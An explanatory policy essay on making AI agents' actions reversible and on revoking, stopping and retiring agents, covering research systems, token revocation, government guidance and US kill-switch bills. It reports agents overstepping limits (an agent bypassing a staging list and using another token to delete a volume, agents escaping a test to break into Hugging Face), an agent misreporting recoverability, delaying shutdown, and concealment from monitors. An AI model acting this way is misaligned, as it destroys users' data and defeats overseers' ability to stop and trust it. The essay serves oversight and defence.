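Staging an agent's changes reduces the need for an undo. The proposed changes go onto a list, the user compares them with the current state, and nothing takes effect until the user approves it. Railway offers this for changes to a customer's systems, and lets the user discard individual items. Such a list would have shown Crane that the PocketOS agent was about to delete a volume, but the agent bypassed it by sending the command straight to the API. Staging is reliable only if the agent's credentials let it propose changes but not carry them out. Abdelwahab claims that Railway's newer connection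 for AI tools has a fixed set of functions, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". At most, this is true of agents that use that connection and can't find another token.

None of these methods works well when a job involves several companies, because nobody can restore a snapshot of all of them. The saga pattern, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, deals with this by pairing each step with a compensating action. Suppose an agent opens an account with a supplier, places an order and pays a deposit, and then learns that the supplier can't deliver in time. The runtime works backwards:

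1. It requests a refund of the deposit.
2. It cancels the order.
3. It closes the account.

The sequence matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the runtime closed the account first, it might have no way to cancel the order. The runtime also has to record each step before carrying it out, or a crash could leave an order that isn't on its list. A compensating action can also fail. If the supplier refuses the refund, for example, a person has to take over.

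### Which actions can be undone

Two papers from 2026 sort an agent's actions by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. "Reversible" actions have an exact inverse. "Compensable" actions have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can bring about an acceptable result. "Irreversible" actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

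Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). R1 covers exact restoration, R2 covers compensation at a limited, predictable cost, and R3 covers cases where recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. R1 requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the person or agent restoring it can do so without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

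The table applies both sets of definitions to five common actions:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Reversible | R1 with a saved copy, possibly R4 without one | Whether anything saved the old version |
| Change a customer record | Reversible | R1 if the old value is on record and no outsider has acted on the new one | Whether, say, a parcel has gone to the wrong address |
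| Pay an invoice | Irreversible after settlement | R2 with an assured refund, R3 if it depends on the payee | Who can return the money |
| Send an email | Compensable | R4 | Whether a correction repairs the harm |
| Delete the only backup | Irreversible | R4 | Whether the service delays the deletion |

Zhai and colleagues treat a correction as adequate compensation for an email, but Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. A correction is enough for an invitation with the wrong date, but not for an email that discloses a patient's diagnosis to her employer. Software can't reliably distinguish these cases, so R4 is the safer default, at least for messages that go to new recipients or have attachments.

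Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system that receives it. Before April 2026, Railway customers couldn't undo a volume deletion sent through the API. Now they can undo it within 48 hours. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible action, a better model or planner can't remove the resulting loss. The remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

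Assigning these classes correctly is harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect, and 115 of the remaining 203 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model and gave 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the draft. Nearly all the others were stricter. Many of the differences depended on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. A regulator should therefore test a provider's claim that an action is reversible before relying on it.

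### Several actions in a row

Even if each action is easy to undo, the whole job may not be. Suppose an agent takes five steps, and each can be undone with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all five can be undone is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. For a job of twenty steps, it falls to about 0.36.

The steps may not be independent. For example, if all five compensating actions use the same token and it has expired, they all fail. The chance of reversing the whole job ranges from 75%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if the steps always succeed or fail together. A provider that advertises a 95% success rate for individual actions has therefore revealed little about whether a customer can reverse a whole job.

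Before an agent acts, a research system called POLAR searches a hand-written list of tools for a way to undo the action and scores that method from 0 to 1. It rates a sequence of actions by its lowest-scoring step. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) set the system to block any action whose score is below 0.80. Five steps that score 0.95 each would pass, but if the scores were probabilities, which they aren't, the chance of undoing all five would be 0.77, below the limit. The rule is therefore good at catching a single irreversible action but poor at catching small risks that add up.

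Two other systems undo an agent's actions themselves. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, which has a model write the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of actions. It also keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them if a measure of severity gets worse. Kang and colleagues object that with both systems, people can examine the rollback only after the agent has acted.

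Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a simplified version of SagaLLM's method on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They tested six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and method. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business, and the simplified SagaLLM method raised it in seven. Most of the gains came from weaker models on the airline tasks. The strongest model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.57 with the SagaLLM method and to 0.54 with POLAR, and its shop scores fell by about half. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm either method prevented, and the simplified version may perform differently from SagaLLM itself. But they suggest that restricting a capable agent to actions it can undo makes it noticeably less useful.

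Parallax separates the model from the program that carries out actions, checks each action in between, and saves the current state before anything destructive. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested it by sending 280 harmful actions straight to that program, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. Parallax blocked 98.9% of them with its default settings and all of them with its strictest. These figures don't measure how reliably it restores the saved state.

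Zhai and colleagues studied how an agent can adjust when a user changes their mind halfway through a job. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't simply be reversed, goes back to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. However, the procedure as printed runs its compensating actions from the earliest to the latest, so with the supplier it would close the account before cancelling the order.

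Research on undoing an agent's actions is still scarce. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 27 (about 6%) have a rollback mechanism, though they describe their collection as a map of the field and not a complete count.

### Restoring an agent does not restore the world

A runtime can always return an agent's memory to an earlier point by deleting the later text, as Zhai and colleagues note, but this doesn't reverse a payment that has already reached somebody's bank.

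In a hypothetical case, a runtime saves a checkpoint at 10:00, when invoice 4417 is unpaid. At 10:02 the agent pays it. At 10:05 the agent makes an unrelated mistake, and its owner restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory now lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Many payment services reject a repeated request if it carries the same identifier as the first, but the restored agent may write a request with a new identifier.

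To prevent this, the runtime can derive the identifier from the invoice number, so that a second attempt is always recognizable as a repeat. It should also keep a record of completed payments outside the checkpoint and check it before paying. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that similarly records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent can retry.

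The opposite mismatch occurs if the outside system is restored but the agent's memory is not, because the agent may then rely on a file that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the memory and the environment to the same point and carries over only the lessons of the failed attempt. After the rollback, "this door needs a key" is still true, but "I have the key" may not be. In tests of long tasks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. It requires an environment that a program can fully restore, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in a business.

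Crane ran into this kind of mismatch even though no agent had been restored. After he loaded the three-month-old backup, PocketOS had no accounts for his newest customers, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them because its records had not been rolled back. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. Whoever restores one system after an accident needs a list of the other systems that have changed since the backup.

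### What reversibility costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost. Suppose 2% of a company's 500 GB database changes each day. Seven full daily copies take 3,500 GB, while a copy-on-write system needs about 70 GB for a week of changes. The cost is higher for video or other large files that change often.

Delaying a deletion conflicts with privacy. Someone who deletes medical records from a service may want them gone at once, and a company may be legally required to erase them. An owner should be able to skip the delay, but only by a method the agent can't use, such as confirming on a second device.

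Approvals take up people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that the agents would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, or about three times for every two runs. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. A looser rule that required approval only for the most serious actions would have cut the total to 1,087. But in a set of 29 successful attacks on agents, the looser rule would have flagged the harmful action in 9, while the stricter rules would have flagged it in all 29.

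People who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought. Sufi approved 139 of the AI model's suggested ratings in batches, even though some of the suggestions contained errors. Automatically backing up private files beforehand made only one of the 1,904 requests unnecessary. Most of the other actions involved something that a saved file can't repair.

A rollback can also destroy work that people did after the agent's mistake. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's edits. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files that somebody had edited afterward. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the file's versions from before the agent's edit, just after it and now, removed the agent's work and kept the later edit if the two were in separate paragraphs.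 If the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

Another test used Git, a system that records successive versions of code. A colleague had saved a new version after the agent's. The command to go back one version removed the colleague's work from the current version and kept the agent's. A restore function should therefore check whether anything has changed since the agent acted, and show the user what she would lose.

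### What a duty of reversibility could demand

No law can make every action reversible, so a duty has to vary with how far each action can be reversed. It should apply to agents that can delete or overwrite data, make payments or change who has access to a system.

The company that stores the data should have the main duty to make deletions reversible. Cursor couldn't have restored a volume at Railway, but Railway could delay deletions, and began doing so within days of the accident. The delay should apply to every route into the system, including the API, and cover backups too. Railway's 48-hour delay seems too short. The PocketOS agent acted on a Friday afternoon, and a business that closes for the weekend wouldn't have noticed until the delay had run out. Seven days, which is how long Neon typically keeps its history, would be a more sensible minimum for business data.

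The agent's provider controls the runtime, so it can save a copy of a file before the agent overwrites it and block the edit if the save fails, as in Waghmare and Sufi's rules. For an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing a confidential document to a stranger, the provider should have the runtime ask the user first, through a channel that the agent can't answer itself. Crane suggests a text message, an email or typing the name of the volume, though on some computers an agent that controls the keyboard or the mailbox could complete any of these.

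Providers should also give users accurate information about recovery that doesn't come from the model. Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because the agent told him it was gone. After a large deletion, the runtime could display a fixed message, written by the provider's staff, with a link to the restore function and the deadline for using it.

The deployer is responsible for the credentials. It should give the agent the narrowest token that will do the job, keep other tokens off the machine, and practise restoring its backups. Crane's case shows the limits of blaming the deployer, because he didn't know what his token could do. A company that issues tokens should tell customers, on the screen where they create a token, whether that token can delete data.

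The duty could be lighter for small developers, who might object to the expense. For a free mail agent on a home computer, it could be just to move messages to the trash instead of erasing them and to keep a log that the agent can't edit. A company that sells agents for live business systems can afford to do much more.

A regulator could test the duty by giving an agent a copy of a customer's system, with every credential normally on the machine, and telling it to delete the database. A second person would then add new records. An ordinary customer would have an hour to restore the lost data without the vendor's help. The product would pass if the old records came back, the new ones survived and no payment went out twice.

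## Switching off and retiring agents inside an organisation

Crane didn't know what his token could do, even though he ran his own company. In a large organisation, the knowledge needed to switch off an agent is split among several people. The employee who set it up knows what it does, the administrator controls its accounts, and an outside supplier may run the server it works on. Somebody has to start putting this knowledge together before there is an emergency.

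*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and Australia's partners, describes a procurement agent that would be hard to switch off. A company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

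Suppose an administrator at a manufacturer notices two such payments. Her company's procurement agent runs on a company server and makes 10 calls a minute to other systems. It starts at six every morning and whenever an invoice arrives by email. It has also started two subagents, one on the same server to compare prices and one on a rented cloud server to answer suppliers.

### Finding the agent and what belongs to it

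The administrator first needs an inventory entry showing which account the agent uses, where it runs, which tokens it holds, what starts it, which subagents it has and who depends on its work. The joint guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its authorised roles, and regularly comparing that registry with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal unregistered agents, as well as entries for agents that stopped long ago but may still have working tokens.

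The guidance also recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. If an employee set up an agent without telling anyone, it couldn't log in. This works only for systems that check the registry, so a supplier's website will still accept the agent if the employee has given it her password.

Each agent should also have its own identity. If the procurement agent uses a buyer's account, the administrator can't cut off the agent without cutting off the buyer, and the logs don't show which of them approved a payment. If six agents share one account and one is faulty, she has to stop all six or leave the faulty one running.

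To find unregistered agents, an administrator can check the software installed on company computers, the outside applications that employees have allowed into their work accounts, and network traffic to model providers. None of these checks is enough alone. For example, an agent on an employee's own laptop may appear only in the list of outside applications.

### Revoking access: how 600 calls can follow a revocation

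The administrator cuts off access early because the agent, its subagents and any attacker with a copy of a token all depend on it. An agent often holds a refresh token, which it can use to get a new access token if she cancels only the current one. She therefore has to cancel the refresh token or disable the agent's identity, and then deal with the access tokens already in use.

If an administrator revokes an agent's access when its token has 60 minutes left, the agent's next call to the finance system fails, provided that system checks every call for revocation. If the system checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, an agent making 10 calls a minute can make 600 more. The administrator's screen may show its access as revoked the whole time.

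| Situation at the moment of revocation | Longest further access | Most further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Services check every call | None | 0 |
| Services check every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 |
| No check, token has 10 minutes left | 10 minutes | 100 |
| No check, token has 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 600 |
| No check, 60 minutes left, but the runtime stops after 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 |
| No check, the agent and two subagents each have such a token and work at the same rate | 60 minutes | 1,800 |

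The fifth row assumes nobody else has a copy of the token. If an attacker has one, stopping the runtime doesn't end their access.

The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and a central service that checks identity and permission for each request. Checking each request protects better, because short-lived tokens only reduce the number of calls an agent can make, and a single call deleted PocketOS's data. If a service can't check whether a credential has been revoked, the administrator should also block the agent's account within that service. In this case, that means asking whoever runs the finance system to block it.

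### How Microsoft and Amazon cut off an identity

An agent can have its own application identity in Microsoft Entra ID, which manages accounts for organisations that use Microsoft's services. When an administrator disables this identity, Entra stops issuing access tokens for it. Tokens already issued usually last 60 to 90 minutes, and many services accept them until they expire. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation shortens this delay by notifying services when an identity loses access, but only some services support it.

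Amazon Web Services gives programs temporary credentials for a "role", which is a set of permissions. An administrator can add a rule to the role that blocks all requests made with credentials issued before a chosen time. Amazon checks the role's permissions at each request, so the rule takes effect quickly even if the credentials would not expire for hours.

Amazon's rule is better suited to an emergency, but it cuts off everything that uses the role, including other agents. It also does not block credentials issued after the chosen moment, so the agent can request new ones unless the administrator has also removed its permission to use the role.

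### Stopping the runtime, the schedules and the subagents

An agent that is refused access may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, so an administrator who revokes a token while the agent is still running should stop the runtime within seconds. If she controls the server and no subagents are running elsewhere, stopping the runtime first may be safer.

To stop the agent, she disables any supervising program that would restart the runtime, then ends the process. If a supplier hosts the runtime, she has to use whatever controls it provides. On the enterprise platforms that can only stop all agents at once, revocation may be the only way to stop just this one.

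She then cancels the agent's six o'clock start and its email trigger. Payments the agent has already approved may be waiting in the finance system, which will send them without further action by the agent, so she has to hold those separately. She also has to redirect other programs that send the agent work, or their requests may pile up and all run at once if somebody restarts the agent.

The subagent on the rented server is the easiest part to miss. The joint guidance advises against letting agents delegate work unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The administrator can use that record to trace the procurement agent's two subagents and anything they have started. Otherwise, she has to search the logs for tokens issued at the agent's request and check every server it could reach. If she misses a subagent, its access still ends when the delegation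 expires.

### Isolating memory, keeping logs and checking that activity has ended

The procurement agent's memory may contain the instruction that led it to approve the false payments. Other agents may read the same memory, so the administrator should block every agent's access to it and preserve a copy for investigators. Deleting it immediately would remove the danger but also the best evidence of how the attack worked. She should also find out which agents have already copied something from the memory.

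Logs need protection from the agent as well as from the clean-up. In another example from the joint guidance, an employee asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The administrator should also save the logs from the finance system and mail server, which record what the agent did even if its own log is incomplete.

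She can't confirm the shutdown by asking the agent. The joint guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. In this case, she could make four checks:

1. Look for the agent's processes and scheduled tasks on both servers.
2. Try each old token with a harmless request, which the service should refuse.
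3. Search the services' logs for successful calls after the revocation, at least until the last token would have expired.
4. Send a test invoice by email, and check again after six the next morning.

If the agent also had a month-end job, she should keep watching until the month has ended. Until then, it is better to leave the agent's identity disabled than to delete it, because any login attempt will appear in the logs under a name she recognises.

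### What Australia, its partners and Singapore tell organisations to do

The Australian Government's AI technical standard has detailed rules on retiring AI systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires government agencies to keep compliance records, disable computing resources dedicated to the system, and securely decommission or repurpose all its computing resources. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents in June 2026. Singapore's addendum, also dated June, supplements security guidelines from 2024 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Securing Agentic AI*, 2026).

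| Text | For whom | Force | What it covers on retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 41 and Australia's agentic addendum | Australian Government agencies | "Must" criteria within a document described as best practice | Processes, memory, tools, logs and computing resources |
| Joint guidance | Developers, vendors and operators, including governments and critical infrastructure | Advice | No separate part on decommissioning, but advice on registries, revocation and logs |
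| Singapore's addendum | Owners of AI systems | Advice, released for public consultation | Supplements guidelines that cover the whole life of a system |

Australia's addendum keeps criterion 147 of Statement 41, on computing resources, and adds three requirements for agents. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, an agency also has to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission any data or memory specific to the agent, and properly remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it.

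These additions match several steps in the procurement example, but none mentions credentials or schedules. An agency could treat a token as one of the agent's "resources", though a token for a shared account isn't unique to one agent. Elsewhere in the addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency warns that failing to decommission an agent in time can lead to "lingering access" and "unintended agent activity", so it evidently knew about the problem. An auditor who checked only the three additions could still pass an agency whose old agent had a working token, so criterion 147 should explicitly require agencies to revoke credentials.

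It is not clear how binding the Australian rules are, although they use the word "must". The Digital Transformation Agency describes its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* as "best practice guidance" but says that agencies using agents "are expected to apply" it. When the main standard came out in July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only encouraged agencies to begin using it. The government seems to expect its own agencies to comply, which is more than ordinary advice but less than a law. Neither document imposes a duty on a private company such as the manufacturer.

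The joint guidance is written for a broader audience and gives more technical detail, but it is mostly about running agents safely, so an organisation has to assemble a shutdown procedure from advice scattered through it. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting the manufacturer's agent approve payments.

The last stage in Singapore's 2024 guidelines covers the end of a system's life, including disposing properly of data and models. Owners "may consider" the practical measures that accompany the guidelines, so Singapore leaves more to the organisation than Australia does. The Chinese industry guide described earlier is more useful than any of these three on one point, because it tells users to test whether a revoked credential still works.

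### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would turn much of this advice into federal standards. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop standards and guidance for organisations in four areas:

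- **Inventory:** finding every agent on an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous list of them
- **Identity:** verifying who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word
- **Monitoring:** detecting data theft, hidden instructions and behaviour outside approved limits in real time
- **Revocation:** allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time

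Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to produce the standards. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, organisations might not have had them before September 2027.

Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes the contractor requirement more narrowly, as applying to companies that bid for new federal contracts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, would help agencies apply the standards.

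This indirect approach could still reach many private users, because a software company that adds a revocation function to win a federal contract will probably sell the same product to everyone else. But a company that doesn't sell to the government would have no duty to add one, and neither would the developers of a free agent for home computers.

Gottheimer's office claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems. The claim is plausible, since employees can install agents themselves and vendors can add them to existing software, but the office cites no survey. Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, which sells services for the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. The standards may still be good, but NIST should check that they don't favour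 one company's way of finding agents.

The sponsors point to the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An inventory would have been of limited use to Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to another company. Real-time monitoring might have helped Hugging Face detect them, but only OpenAI could have revoked the credentials it had issued to them. The inventory requirement would work better for a more ordinary problem, an agent that an employee installed and then forgot about.

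The bill's value to an administrator will depend on how NIST defines revocation. A vendor could claim to let customers revoke access "at any time" even though the agent can make another 600 calls afterwards. NIST should set a maximum delay between the administrator's order and the first refused call, and require vendors to state the delay for each service. Both requirements should also cover subagents. The bill's four areas don't include deleting an agent's memory or reversing its actions, so an organisation could meet all four without doing either.

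When the bill appeared, other AI bills had gained little traction in that session of Congress, according to Axios, which also noted that US officials were urging other governments to regulate AI lightly. Axios also mentioned a bill by Senator Mark Warner under which independent bodies would assess the security practices of companies that sell agents. Proposals to let developers or the state shut down whole models raise different questions about who holds that power.

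### An employee who wants the agent gone

A buyer at the manufacturer may want to remove the procurement agent because it reads her mail and writes to suppliers in her name. The company owns the computer and the mail account, and the administrator may have good reasons to refuse. If the buyer deletes the agent herself, she may leave its access tokens working and destroy its log. Her colleagues may also depend on the agent.

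But the buyer will often be the first to notice a fault, and she shouldn't have to wait for an administrator while the agent sends false orders under her name. It would be fair to let any employee immediately pause an agent that acts through her account, and to leave restarting and removal to the administrator. The pause should cut only the agent's access to her account, so that she can't halt everyone else's work. The administrator would be notified and have to record a reason before restarting the agent.

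Agents that look for fraud or security breaches should be an exception, because an employee who is stealing from the company could otherwise pause the agent that would catch her. She could still report a fault, but someone else should decide whether to stop the agent.

The opposite conflict can arise when an employee installs an agent that the administrator wants to remove. The administrator can revoke its access to company systems and delete company data from company devices. If the agent also manages the employee's private calendar, she should get a chance to save her own data first, unless the delay would be dangerous. They can't settle the dispute well if nobody knows who is in charge of the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to assign responsibility for each agent and human accountability for its decisions, and private companies could usefully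 do the same.

### Deleting data and keeping evidence

The manufacturer has reasons both to delete the agent's data and to keep it. The agent's memory may contain suppliers' bank details and employees' messages, which the manufacturer shouldn't store longer than necessary. But the same files may show who caused the false payments and which other suppliers the attacker contacted.

Australia's rules contain this conflict. Criterion 145 requires agencies to keep records about an AI system, including those created during its retirement, for later audits. Criterion 147 includes wiping servers and storage devices. The addendum also refers to having logs "properly removed or repurposed", which could lead a hurried administrator to erase them. The addendum keeps the existing criteria in force, so the better reading is that an agency must move the records somewhere safe before it wipes anything.

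An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by treating each kind of data differently. It should revoke tokens immediately, because investigators need to know that a token existed and what it allowed, but don't need it to work. This also makes the logs safer to keep, since any token that appears in them no longer works. The agent's memory can go into isolated storage with a deletion date that only the incident's investigators can postpone. The person responsible for the agent shouldn't be able to delete its logs alone, because they may show that person's mistakes.

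Keeping every log forever is also a poor solution. According to the joint guidance, agents' logs can become very large, and much of the content may be repetitive or of no use for oversight. For the procurement agent, the company could keep a compact record of every payment, contract change and message, with the time, the identity used and the earlier value, and delete the rest after the investigation.

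### Stopping at once and keeping a service running

If a factory's procurement agent stops, the factory may run out of parts. *Statement 40* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard requires an agency to define what it will shut down, analyse the effects on its operations, and announce the retirement in advance. The analysis must identify dependencies and any alternatives needed to keep a service going.

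A gradual handover works well for a planned retirement. The company could first replace the agent's token with one that can read records but not approve payments, let buyers make the decisions for a few weeks, and switch the agent off once nobody needs its reports. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* treats shutdown as covering the whole production system, so the plan should include the programs that send the agent work.

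In an emergency, there is no time for such an analysis, because a faulty agent could make 600 calls during the first meeting about it. The organisation should therefore write the analysis when it deploys the agent and update it when other systems begin to depend on the agent. The analysis should name the person who can order a stop without asking anyone else, and explain how people will do the work while the agent is off. At the manufacturer, it could list the parts that run out within two days and their suppliers' telephone numbers.

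The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that systems keep some functions working when others fail. An organisation can do both if it separates the functions beforehand. The manufacturer could stop all payments but let a separate program, without an AI model or the agent's token, continue to report stock levels. If an organisation can't separate the functions, stopping everything is usually safer when an agent is making payments, since buyers can place urgent orders by telephone but may not be able to get the money back. Suddenly stopping an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running could do more harm than the fault. An organisation shouldn't deploy such an agent unless it has a tested replacement that staff can switch to before they stop the agent.

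## United States proposals for a kill switch held by developers and the state

When an administrator cuts off one agent, the model behind it keeps running for everyone else. Several US proposals would require a kill switch for the model itself, an emergency way to stop it from outside without its cooperation. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had criticised the bill, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025).

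Two years later, an attack on Hugging Face revived the idea. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

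### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system or a product that includes one, offers the system to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

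The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Within the same 90 days, it would have to make a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
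- shut the system down

Suspending one account is the most useful of these against an ordinary misbehaving agent, because it doesn't affect anyone else. The company would need to be able to suspend an account for breaches of the law or its terms of service, as well as for serious incidents.

The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated response when there is a credible risk of an incident. The company might slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. But the department would only have to consider these measures, so it could issue a rule that leaves them out. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these wouldn't be due until three months after the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before they see the standards.

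Returning to an earlier version of the model wouldn't restore anything an agent had deleted, and the older model would take over the agent's access token, memory and unfinished job.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
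- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only unintended conduct has to cause a minimum amount of harm. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, uses much higher figures. It defines catastrophic risk partly by 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

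The first kind of incident could be very common. If a programming agent postponed a shutdown to submit its finished work, as one model did in the shutdown experiments, its provider might have to report it to the department within 15 days. The department wouldn't have to prove what the model intended in such a case. The last two kinds are harder to establish because they can depend on a model's intentions or goals.

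The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the attack that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still under way. Congress could fix this by ending the exception as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

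### Emergency orders, appeals and penalties

If the department determines that an incident has occurred, it can order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four steps above. It must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and telemetry (the technical records of its operation). It must also notify operators and users of the order "to the extent practicable", explain how the order might affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, for instance through an audit or inspection, and send Congress a report on the incident.

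If an order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider. If it asks at the last minute, the department has until noon the following Monday to decide, and the request is refused if the department doesn't reply by then. The request doesn't suspend the order. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't let a hospital or shop appeal when its agents have stopped working.

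The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a company earned only the minimum $500 million a year from its model, 25 days of defiance could cost it all of that revenue. A company that earned a hundred times as much could afford to defy the order for far longer.

### The Senate bill and the California order

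Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. One senator's objection blocks only the fast route, though the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* claims that Paul "officially killed" the bill. The ordinary route didn't look promising either, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported on 15 September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on this or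 two other AI bills.

Representative Tom Kean has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites his bill and Lieu's among recent proposals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the analysis on 12 November.

In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. The order gave state officials until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). It didn't require anyone to build one. One proposal for officials to consider would have an independent organisation regularly verify that the switch works, TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports. When he signed the order, Newsom said that a kill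 switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

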